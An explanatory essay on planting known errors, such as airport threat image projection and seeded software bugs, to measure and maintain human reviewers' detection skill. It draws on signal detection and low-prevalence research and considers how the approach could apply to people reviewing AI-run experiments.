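# Planting known errors to measure and maintain human reviewers' ability to find real ones

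## What is deliberate error injection, and what is it for?

Deliberate error injection is the practice of putting known errors into work that people check, usually to see whether the checkers find them. Airport security, software engineering, aviation, nuclear power and experimental physics all have versions of it. At an airport, for example, a screener watching X-ray images of bags sees the outline of a gun and presses a button. If software drew the gun into the image, a message appears saying so. If no message appears, the security team treats the gun as real. If the screener misses a fake gun, the conveyor belt stops, the screen shows that the gun was missed, and the screener has to search the bag.

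Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described this routine when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was starting to install it, with plans for 1,200 machines at 454 airports. The technique is called threat image projection (TIP), and most airports worldwide now use it, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025).

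The projected gun is a planted error, meaning that someone put it there on purpose and has a record of where it is. A natural error is one that arose by itself, such as a bug that a programmer wrote without noticing or a gun that a passenger really packed. Nobody knows how many natural errors a pile of work contains, so nobody can say what share of them a checker found. With planted errors the total is known, so a reviewer who finds seven of ten planted bugs has found 70% of them. Many disputes about the method concern whether she would also find 70% of the natural bugs.

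### Five purposes

People plant errors for at least five reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One use of deliberate error injection is to measure how many errors a particular screener or code reviewer catches. This requires a fair number of planted errors per person, and they must be about as hard to find as natural errors and indistinguishable from them to the person being tested.

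Another purpose is to keep a person alert. A screener can go for years without seeing a bomb, and people miss more of what they rarely see (the prevalence effect). Planting bombs makes them a more common sight. This succeeds if the screener catches more real threats while the planting goes on, even if she learns nothing.

Planted errors can also train reviewers. Each error then has to come with feedback, and the training has worked if reviewers do better after the planting has stopped.

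The remaining purposes mainly concern the work or the system rather than the checker. An organisation may want to estimate how many errors remain in a piece of work. If reviewers found four fifths of the planted bugs, perhaps they found four fifths of the natural ones too. Or it may want to test a system, for instance by cutting off a server to see whether the backup takes over, or by adding a false signal to a physics experiment to see whether the instruments, software and analysts together detect it. A system may fail such a test without any individual being at fault.

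One planted error rarely serves all of these purposes well. Telling a screener immediately that she missed a knife helps her learn, but makes that image a poor test if she sees it again next month. A trainer may want to plant many of the hardest cases, but that would make an estimate of remaining errors unreliable, because the estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones.

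In the FAA's *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) planned to test whether projection could "improve, maintain, and monitor" the performance of people who screened checked baggage for bombs. They treated measurement separately from training and vigilance, and acknowledged that they might not be able to separate learning from motivation when studying training and vigilance. If hit rates rise while projection is running, the screeners may have learned what bombs look like, or they may just be trying harder. So the plan called for a separate test, away from the checkpoint, before and after two weeks of projection. This solution was still imperfect, because such a test contains far more bombs than real baggage does, and people who expect bombs are more likely to report them.

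### From radar screens to program code

The idea is older than airport screening. Systematic research on sustained attention began during the Second World War, after British airborne radar observers searching for submarines proved surprisingly fallible. The obvious remedy was to give observers more to find. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had "often suggested" inserting artificial signals among the real ones, for both radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

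Programmers got the idea from radar. In *The psychology of computer programming*, Weinberg (1971) proposed a system that would introduce random errors into a program under test, record where they were and hide that record from the programmer. He called this "bebugging". Histories of the term usually name SAGE, the American computerised air-defence network, as the model, but Weinberg wrote more generally about surveillance systems, whose operators might watch a screen for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for an unidentified aircraft. He wrote that tests had shown these operators needed some artificial events to stay sufficiently alert. Because the system controlled those events, it could also score their performance.

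That serves both alertness and measurement, and Weinberg wanted it to provide training as well, mainly for overconfident programmers. A programmer faced with planted bugs would know that the program contained errors and that "He did not put them there", which presumably makes them less embarrassing to look for. Weinberg thought that the rate at which someone removed the planted errors could indicate the rate at which he was removing the unknown ones. Soon afterwards Harlan Mills, at IBM, used seeded faults to estimate how many faults a program still contains, which is the use software engineers mostly remember.

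Weinberg admitted that real bugs were harder to simulate convincingly than aircraft on a radar screen. A false blip can look exactly like a true one, but a real bug comes from a person's mistake, such as misunderstanding something or copying a line and forgetting to change it. A bug that a machine inserts at random has no such origin. He still thought the scheme was worth trying.

### Why a checker's skill might need upkeep

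Planting errors to keep people in practice only makes sense if they would otherwise get worse. The classic argument that they would comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines the abilities it relies on.

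Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be proficient. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they recall often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had built up through manual work, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

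According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. When a machine makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot retrace each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training their human operators.

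She recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She did not recommend faking faults in the live system. She noted that others often proposed to cure inattention by artificially raising the rate of signals, but said that raising the rate of computer failures would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. Her objection is strongest if people cannot tell afterwards which failures were staged. The airport message that identifies a projected gun helps with this, though telling people afterwards may not fully solve the problem.

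Cormier and Fobes made a similar case for baggage screening. The screener stops receiving information about what threats look like, and she can easily forget the steps of a complicated inspection. They added that she has a motive not to raise alarms, since nearly all of them turn out to be false and are likely to have unpleasant consequences for her. They therefore predicted that she would become worse at telling bombs from harmless objects and, separately, more reluctant to say "bomb".

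These are arguments and predictions, but there is also a measurement from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

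Nobody randomised the before and after periods, so the change may have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and general trends over time as possible explanations. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, although the association with AI exposure remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Even if the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so it is hard to believe that they forgot within three months what a polyp looks like. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully, which would call for something to keep them alert more than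 for lessons.

Machine-learning research has begun to move into the arrangement that Bainbridge described. In an AI-run experiment, an AI system writes most of the code, runs the experiment and drafts the write-up. A person then checks the result, including whether the code does what the write-up claims, whether the comparison is fair and whether the logged numbers support the conclusion. Researchers who used to write their own experiments ran into their own bugs and learned where to look for them. Someone who mainly reviews finished work gets less of that practice, and someone who starts out as a reviewer may never have had it. The colonoscopy example makes this worry more than hypothetical, though it is only an analogy, since finding a polyp on a video and finding a flaw in an analysis are very different tasks.

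### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners missed 12% of the projected threats. We can't judge that rate without knowing how often the same screeners stopped harmless bags, because a screener who stopped every bag would miss no threats.

Suppose three reviewers each check 200 experiments, 100 with a planted bug and 100 that are sound. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of the faulty experiments that she reports as faulty, and her false alarm rate is the share of the sound ones that she reports as faulty.

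| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Carla | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

On hits alone Ben beats Anna. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such results, gives a different answer. It assumes that each experiment leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty experiments arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones do, but the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer picks a threshold, the criterion, and says "faulty" whenever her suspicion exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

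d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(90%) is 1.28, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Anna's d' is therefore 0.84 − (−1.28), and Ben's is 1.28 − (−0.84). Both come to 2.12. The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which gives 0.22 for Anna and −0.22 for Ben. Ben is more liberal, meaning that he needs less evidence than Anna to say "faulty", so he has more hits and more false alarms. A stern memo from her manager might shift Anna's criterion to match Ben's overnight without improving her ability to tell faulty work from sound. Carla is better at that than either of them.

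Anna and Ben tie only if the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues tested this assumption with 31 professional screeners, whom they told to judge some images as usual and others more liberally. A valid measure of ability should have stayed the same, but d' fell when the screeners judged more liberally. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which makes their curve wider. The researchers recommend reporting a second measure alongside d', called d_a, with the harmless curve set to half the width of the other. On that measure, Ben scores higher than Anna, 2.15 to 1.88. Bugs in experiments surely vary in difficulty too, which is a reason not to rely on d' alone when two reviewers differ a lot in how readily they flag a bug.

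Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and found that individual screeners' rates of alarms on bags without a projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%. They could not count all of these as false alarms, because some of the bags may have held a real prohibited item. They proposed recording the real finds separately and subtracting them. Anyone who plants bugs in live research will likewise have to check whether any unplanted bugs that reviewers report are real.

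## Do planted targets help people find real ones?

Planted targets usually help in the laboratory, in the sense that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more frequent. But much of the improvement comes from people being more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. The evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look through hundreds of pictures for something like a weapon or a tumour, and the experimenter controls how often one appears.

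### How much rarity matters

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures loosely modelled on X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Professionals show the same effect. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which his group had radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the group also mixed the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work, spread over many months so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double the share they missed when half of the cases were cancers. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Real screening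 misses an estimated 20–30% of cancers, so Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of those misses. That is a rough guess, since his group had chosen fairly subtle cancers.

Wolfe's group deliberately planted too few cancers in the hospital to help radiologists find more, because they wanted to know how radiologists perform when cancer is rare. If they had planted enough to make cancer common, the radiologists would probably have missed fewer cases, but the result would no longer have described their ordinary work. Improving performance therefore requires a rate of planting that is too high for measuring everyday performance.

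A test with many targets can still show who is good at the job. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students the same search twice, with a target in half of the pictures one time and in a tenth of them the other. Accuracy on the two versions correlated at 0.67. So a short drill with many planted errors may rank people fairly well, even if they all do better on it than in their ordinary work.

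### Why people miss what they rarely see

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of the effect, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010. On this account, when targets are rare, a searcher wants more evidence before she calls an item a target, and she gives up sooner when she has found nothing. Suppose an airport screener notices a dark, ambiguous shape beside a laptop. If she has seen three guns this morning, she may well call it a gun. If she hasn't seen one for a year, she will probably take it for something harmless, such as a hairdryer. Or she may send the bag on before she looks beside the laptop, and never see the shape.

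When Wolfe and Van Wert put weapons in 98% of simulated bags, people erred in the other direction, with more false alarms, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. People did not answer "present" any faster, although that answer was nearly always correct. This counts against the idea that people rush whichever answer they give most often.

Separate evidence suggests that people quit searching early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. Peltier and Becker found a correlation of 0.79 between how long a student searched before answering "absent" and how accurate that student was when targets were rare. But Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that when Wolfe's group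 made people take longer over a difficult search, those people missed as many targets as before. Perhaps careful people both take longer and find more, and making people wait does not make them more careful.

Another explanation is that people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and half of them could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

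| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Participants who could correct themselves missed far fewer rare tools, and the remaining differences in the last column could be due to chance. Of their corrections, 94% turned a miss into a hit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see the rare target, but only after they have already pressed "absent".

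For participants without the key, d' calculated from the averages is about 3.7 at every level of rarity, while the criterion c rises from 0.59 to 1.37 as tools become rarer. These figures suggest that people could tell tools from toys equally well at every level but said "tool" less readily when tools were rare. The estimates are imprecise because each false alarm rate in the table is based on only four to seven presses. They also cannot settle the dispute, because accidentally pressing the more frequently used key would also produce more misses and fewer false alarms when tools are rare.

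Later experiments counted against Fleck and Mitroff's explanation. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Chen and Howe conclude from this that slips matter in easy, fast searches but do not explain the effect in difficult ones. Peltier and Becker count two failures to replicate the correction-key result, and note that Mitroff later published a paper reporting the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff had already doubted that slips mattered in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They thought that rarity itself might not matter there either, citing a laboratory study of radiologists that had found no significant effect, but the mammograms that Wolfe's group later planted in a working hospital suggest that rarity does matter.

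### Bursts and decoys

In 2007 Wolfe's group reported several attempts to counteract the prevalence effect. They had people search in pairs, slowed them down, mixed common targets with rare ones and put several targets in one picture. Peltier and Becker write that the only method that helped people find more of the rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common.

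In the design Chen and Howe describe, participants practised on 300 pictures and then searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags without being told whether their answers were right. Of these images, 20 (2%) contained a weapon. To help people find those weapons, the search was interspersed with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in the bursts contained a planted weapon, 200 in total, and participants learned after each answer whether it was correct.

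The bursts of frequent weapons reduced misses. *Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract from the group, reports that people missed 45% of rare weapons without bursts and 21% with them, close to the 18% they missed when weapons were common. Bursts had failed in an earlier version of the experiment because people lowered their standard for reporting a weapon when weapons became common and raised it again as soon as the burst ended. The successful version gave feedback only during the bursts, so people's only reliable information about how often weapons appeared came from periods when they were common. But false alarms rose along with hits, and d' stayed about the same.

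Wolfe's group also tried decoys, which are frequent targets added to a search for a rare one. When people were looking for any tool, frequently seeing one kind helped them find a rare kind. But putting a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help people find a gun that was in 1% of them, even though both were targets. People presumably judged the likelihood of each separately. If reviewers do the same, planting many misspelt variable names will not help them notice that an experiment has been scored on its own training data.

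A more recent experiment suggests that an unrelated target can even make detection worse. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, tested an idea taken from a practice in the aquatics community. Participants watched a display of pulsing grey discs for any that stayed faint for too long, and half of them also had to respond to a red circle that flashed up occasionally. With the red circles, people found no more of the rare targets and missed more of the common ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. The "rare" targets appeared with a probability of 25%, so they were not very rare, and the red circle looked nothing like a faint disc. Lifeguards might respond differently to a probe that looks like a drowning swimmer.

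Bursts have worked best with people whose job is to search. Wolfe's group tested them on cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and on 125 newly trained US airport officers. The officers first searched three sets of simulated bags in which threats were rare. They then searched a set in which half the bags held a threat and they received full feedback, followed by another set with rare threats. They did better on the final set than on the first three, though extra practice may account for some of the gain. Chen and Howe report that bursts raised both hits and d' in both professions. They suggest that rarity lowers d' for only some kinds of image, so a remedy for rarity can restore d' only for those kinds.

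The benefit does not last. According to Chen and Howe, it wears off over a few dozen pictures.

Telling people that they missed targets can help them find real ones even when nothing was planted. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, told people that they had missed targets in pictures that contained none. They then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, gave people searching mammograms exaggerated summaries of their misses, and these people became too ready to report cancer. An employer who lied like this would lose the reviewers' trust once they found out. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer can truthfully tell them so.

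### Catch trials instead of a second reader

Chen and Howe ran the experiments that come closest to testing whether planted errors are worth the time they take. Breast Screen Victoria, a large Australian screening service, has two radiologists view each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. If only one viewed each mammogram, each radiologist would have half as many to read. Chen and Howe proposed filling the time saved with catch trials, which are fake cases that always contain a tumour. They expected this to raise d' for the same amount of work.

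Chen and Howe's participants were mostly undergraduates. In the first experiment, the "tumour" was a faint letter T in visual noise, and a similar-looking L stood for a harmless lump. Ts appeared in 4% of the real pictures. Adding catch trials, which were pictures with fake Ts, raised the overall share to 44%, or about five fakes for every seven real pictures. The fake Ts looked exactly like the real ones, but participants knew beforehand that there would be fakes and why, because radiologists would have to know too. They received feedback only on the fakes. The second experiment used the same procedure with blurred discs, which look more like tumours and are harder to tell from the background. Chen and Howe scored only the real pictures, after other participants had reviewed the first participants' answers.

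| | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer "absent", two readers | 13.5 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Average time to answer "absent", one reader plus catch trials | 22.8 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| Odds that catch trials gave the higher hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds that catch trials gave the higher false alarm rate | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Odds that catch trials gave the higher d' | 3.2 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

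With letters, people searched much longer before giving up, as the account of early quitting predicts. Their d' may also have improved, but the odds were 3.2 to 1, or a probability of about 76%, which is weak evidence. With discs, people gave up no later than before, and the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. The odds that d' had improved were slightly worse than even. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They saw no reason to expect radiologists to benefit more than students, since radiologists also raise false alarms on about 20% of difficult mammograms.

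This result is weaker evidence against planted errors than it looks. Chen and Howe compared a single reader who saw fakes with two readers who did not, rather than the same reviewers with and without fakes. The fakes therefore had to make up for the loss of a second reader, and the hit rate was probably still higher with fakes. The rules for settling doubtful cases also differed. Under the catch-trial scheme, a picture that the first reader had flagged counted as a tumour if either of two reviewers agreed, whereas under double reading a picture that only one reader had flagged went to a single reviewer. The second reviewer may have let through some of the extra false alarms. Each experiment also had only seven pairs of first readers, so small differences in d' would have been hard to detect. The experiments do show that when targets are hard to tell from background, people who see many fakes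 get extra hits but also many extra false alarms.

### Should people hear their scores?

The evidence suggests that giving reviewers as much feedback as possible is not sensible, even though feedback made the bursts work. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches with rare targets (in 1–30% of pictures) and searches with targets in about half. On average, rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The change in d' was 0.13 standard deviations and could have been zero.

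The shift in criterion was almost one standard deviation larger (0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When targets are rare, searchers are nearly always told that they were right and there was no target, and after hundreds of repetitions they learn to expect none.

The finding about feedback is weaker than the one about rarity. Its confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and it was one of two significant results among 24 regressions, where chance alone would produce about one. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, possibly because journals preferred striking results. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

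More direct tests support this. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the pictures. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts and gave up sooner when Ts were rare. In a second experiment, 98 people searched without feedback. When Ts were rare, they didn't miss more of them or give up sooner, but they did raise more false alarms. Cox also co-wrote the meta-analysis, but Caruso and colleagues cite other groups who found that feedback strengthened the effect when people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. In the blood-cell experiments, this was true of experts as well as novices.

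Still, withholding feedback will not eliminate the effect by itself. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and without the correction key their participants missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. But they had told participants before each block how common tools would be. Similarly, radiologists seldom learn promptly whether they were right, but they know that cancer is rare. The effect seems to depend on how common searchers believe targets are, and feedback is only one source of that belief.

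People who plant errors should therefore tell reviewers about every planted error, whether found or missed, but should not send them frequent messages confirming that sound work was sound. Airport projection software already comes close to this, since its message appears only when there was a fake threat in the bag. Periodic scores are probably safe too. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that summaries after a block of pictures made the criterion stricter, although all six estimates came from a single publication. The wording of the scores may matter, since "you missed three of the ten planted bugs" suggests that there are bugs to find, while "four of the 200 experiments you checked were faulty" suggests that faults are rare.

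### What might carry over to code

In all of these experiments, people looked at images or moving displays, usually for a few seconds at a time, and didn't have to follow an argument. A researcher reviewing the code for an experiment may look straight at a faulty line and see nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how it fits with another file. Looking longer won't help her if she doesn't understand what the code is supposed to do, and seeing many planted bugs is unlikely to teach her this unless someone explains them.

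Like a baggage screener, however, she has to decide how odd something must look before she raises it, and when she has read enough. After approving fifty experiments in a row, she would very likely be more inclined to accept a strange number and to skim the last file. Planted bugs could plausibly curb both habits. Slips of the finger are probably less of a problem for her, because approving an experiment takes much longer than pressing a key, and she can usually go back if she suddenly realises her mistake.

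The extra false alarms may also do less harm in reviewing experiments than in breast screening, where a false alarm frightens a healthy patient and leads to further tests. A reviewer who wrongly suspects a bug can often check by rerunning part of the experiment, though this will take a lot of time and computing if the original run took a week on many processors.

Whether rarity is a problem depends on how many AI-run experiments contain errors. If a third of them do, reviewers will get plenty of practice without planted errors. But a particular kind of error may be rare even if errors overall are common, and the result with the water bottle and the gun suggests that practice on common kinds won't help reviewers find the rare one.

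One remedy needs no planted errors. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, with about 40 adults in each, in which people had to pick the item in every picture that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the prevalence effect. A reviewer could likewise be required to name the step most likely to be wrong in every experiment, including those she approves. This would take little effort to try, and she would have to look for a possible error in order to answer.

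The hardest result to apply to reviewing experiments is how quickly the benefit of a burst fades. A few dozen pictures take a few minutes to check, while a few dozen experiments could take a reviewer weeks. An occasional burst of planted bugs might be enough if the benefit fades with the number of items checked, but if it fades with time, it would be gone before she finished reading the next experiment.

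## What does threat image projection at airports measure?

Threat image projection measures how often a screener reacts to weapons that software has drawn into X-ray images. If the images are numerous and difficult enough, the score ranks screeners fairly well by their ability to find real weapons. But it overstates how many real weapons they would find, and at most checkpoints it doesn't measure how often they stop harmless bags. Whether projection makes anyone better at finding real weapons is much less certain, although that is one of the main reasons for using it.

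### What happens during a projection

*Threat image projection system*, a US patent filed in 1998, describes the routine. A manager first sets how often the software should add an item, counted in bags rather than hours, and the mix of items, such as 30% bombs, 20% guns and 10% knives. For each projection, the software picks an item from its library and checks whether it would fit in the bag, since a rifle in a purse would obviously be fake. If the item is too big, the software cancels the projection and tells the screener, because she may have glimpsed part of the item.

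If the item fits, the software merges it with the image of the bag. Overlapping objects show through each other in X-ray images, so the software has to adjust the item's colour and brightness for whatever lies above or below it. The screener then has a few seconds (the patent suggests six) to press the "threat" button. The software shows her whether she found or missed the item and records the result.

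The bag itself might contain a real weapon, so someone still has to check it. At the airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a screener who found a fake had to examine the image again without it. If she flagged an image that had no fake, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

Airports typically project items onto 1–4% of bags. In the European Union, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports require a screener whose hit rate is below a set minimum to take extra training and pass a test before she may screen bags again. The legal basis is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research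 centre that sells screening software to airports, the periodic evaluation also covers how often screeners raise alarms on bags without a projection. The rules also cap the average hit rate for an image library, so that it does not become too easy, and require airports to renew some of the images every year. Buser and colleagues note that some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

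### Fake items and fake bags

At a checkpoint the screener can see the passenger's bag, so the software can only add an item to the image of that bag. When the screener can't see the luggage, as in most screening of checked baggage, the software can show a complete pre-recorded image of a bag that isn't there. Experts can inspect these images beforehand and discard any that look wrong.

Whole-bag images also make it easy to measure false alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a library for checked baggage in which experts combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty. The library also contained every bag without its bomb. A screener who reports a bomb in one of these harmless bags raises a false alarm. The airport can then calculate d' from her hit rate and false alarm rate.

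When the software adds items to passengers' own bags, nobody knows for certain what the other bags contain. Screeners also reject bags for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as a large bottle of water or a laptop the passenger forgot to take out. The system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied recorded just the total number of rejected bags without a projection, so the researchers could analyse only hit rates.

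A research team could copy the whole-bag method by giving reviewers complete past experiments, some with a planted bug and some without. But confirming that an experiment is sound would be harder than confirming that a suitcase contains no bomb.

### How many projections make a reliable score?

A screener's score depends partly on how difficult her images happen to be. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed 16,329 projections at a large European airport. Screeners missed more items when the software showed them from an awkward angle or behind other objects. A screener who gets many knives seen edge-on will therefore tend to score lower than an equally good screener who gets easier views.

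Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between screeners and 20% from luck. Buser and colleagues estimated reliability from 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added an item to 2.9% of bags. For each half-year, the researchers paired every screener's consecutive projections and randomly assigned one of each pair to group A and the other to group B. They then calculated how closely screeners' hit rates in the two groups matched, and averaged the result over 10,000 random splits. If scores were mostly luck, a screener who did well on one group would be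 little more likely than anyone else to do well on the other.

Each group contains only half of a screener's projections, so this correlation understates the reliability of her full score. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of projections would raise the reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82, and quadrupling it would raise the reliability to 0.90. The formula assumes, among other things, that all the items measure the same ability. This may not be true of projections, because every screener sees different items in different bags and her ability may change over six months. But Buser and colleagues found that the formula's predictions agreed closely with reliabilities calculated directly from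 various numbers of projections.

| Reliability | Projections needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Projections needed, eighth half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

Textbooks on testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By that standard, most of these screeners saw too few projections in the last six months for anyone to judge them individually.

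Groups of screeners are easier to assess than individuals because luck averages out. CASRA cites a study by Meuter and Lacherez, who used projection data to show that screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. In CASRA's own simulation, run with Oslo Airport, screeners worked for an hour without getting worse. CASRA gives several possible reasons for the difference, including that its participants knew they were taking a test and may have tried harder. If they did, that supports planting errors in ordinary work, where people are less likely to make a special effort.

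### Why higher scores made the measure worse

The number of projections needed for a given reliability roughly doubled over the four years. Hit rates had risen to about 90% towards the end, and the screeners' scores had become more alike. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones because nearly everyone does well.

Suppose, for example, that screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that each screener sees 100 projections. Luck then adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, so reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 0.69. If the average rises to 90% and the standard deviation of true hit rates halves to 3 points, the error shrinks only to 3 points, so reliability falls to 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 0.5.

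In this example, the error in each screener's hit rate has fallen from 4 points to 3, so the measurement is more precise. The same happened at the airport, where errors shrank but real differences between screeners shrank faster. The later scores were therefore worse for ranking screeners, but no worse for checking whether a screener had reached a fixed minimum, provided she saw as many projections as before. The European rule uses a fixed minimum, so low reliability is less of a problem for it than the table suggests.

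Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates had risen because screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so most could have stayed in use for years. Its two libraries held about 2,000 images at a time, showing roughly 500 objects from four angles each. At the average rate of 345 projections per half-year, a screener who stayed for all eight half-years would have seen each object five or six times. That isn't many, but a screener might still remember an unusual bomb.

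Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This restores the differences between screeners' scores but makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the average will drop even if nobody has become worse. An airport that wants to track its screeners' performance over time would have to keep some old items as a fixed reference.

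Hofer and Schwaninger had found much lower reliability for cabin baggage in 2005. The correlation between screeners' hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months, and correlations between successive months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw whole-bag images, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Hofer and Schwaninger suspected that reliability was low for cabin baggage because the items were so easy to detect that most screeners already scored near the maximum, and because random placement in real bags made difficulty vary too much. Buser and colleagues' results suggest that the first cause mattered more, because reliability in their study reached 0.7 with about 100 randomly placed items as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%.

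### Do the scores predict who finds real weapons?

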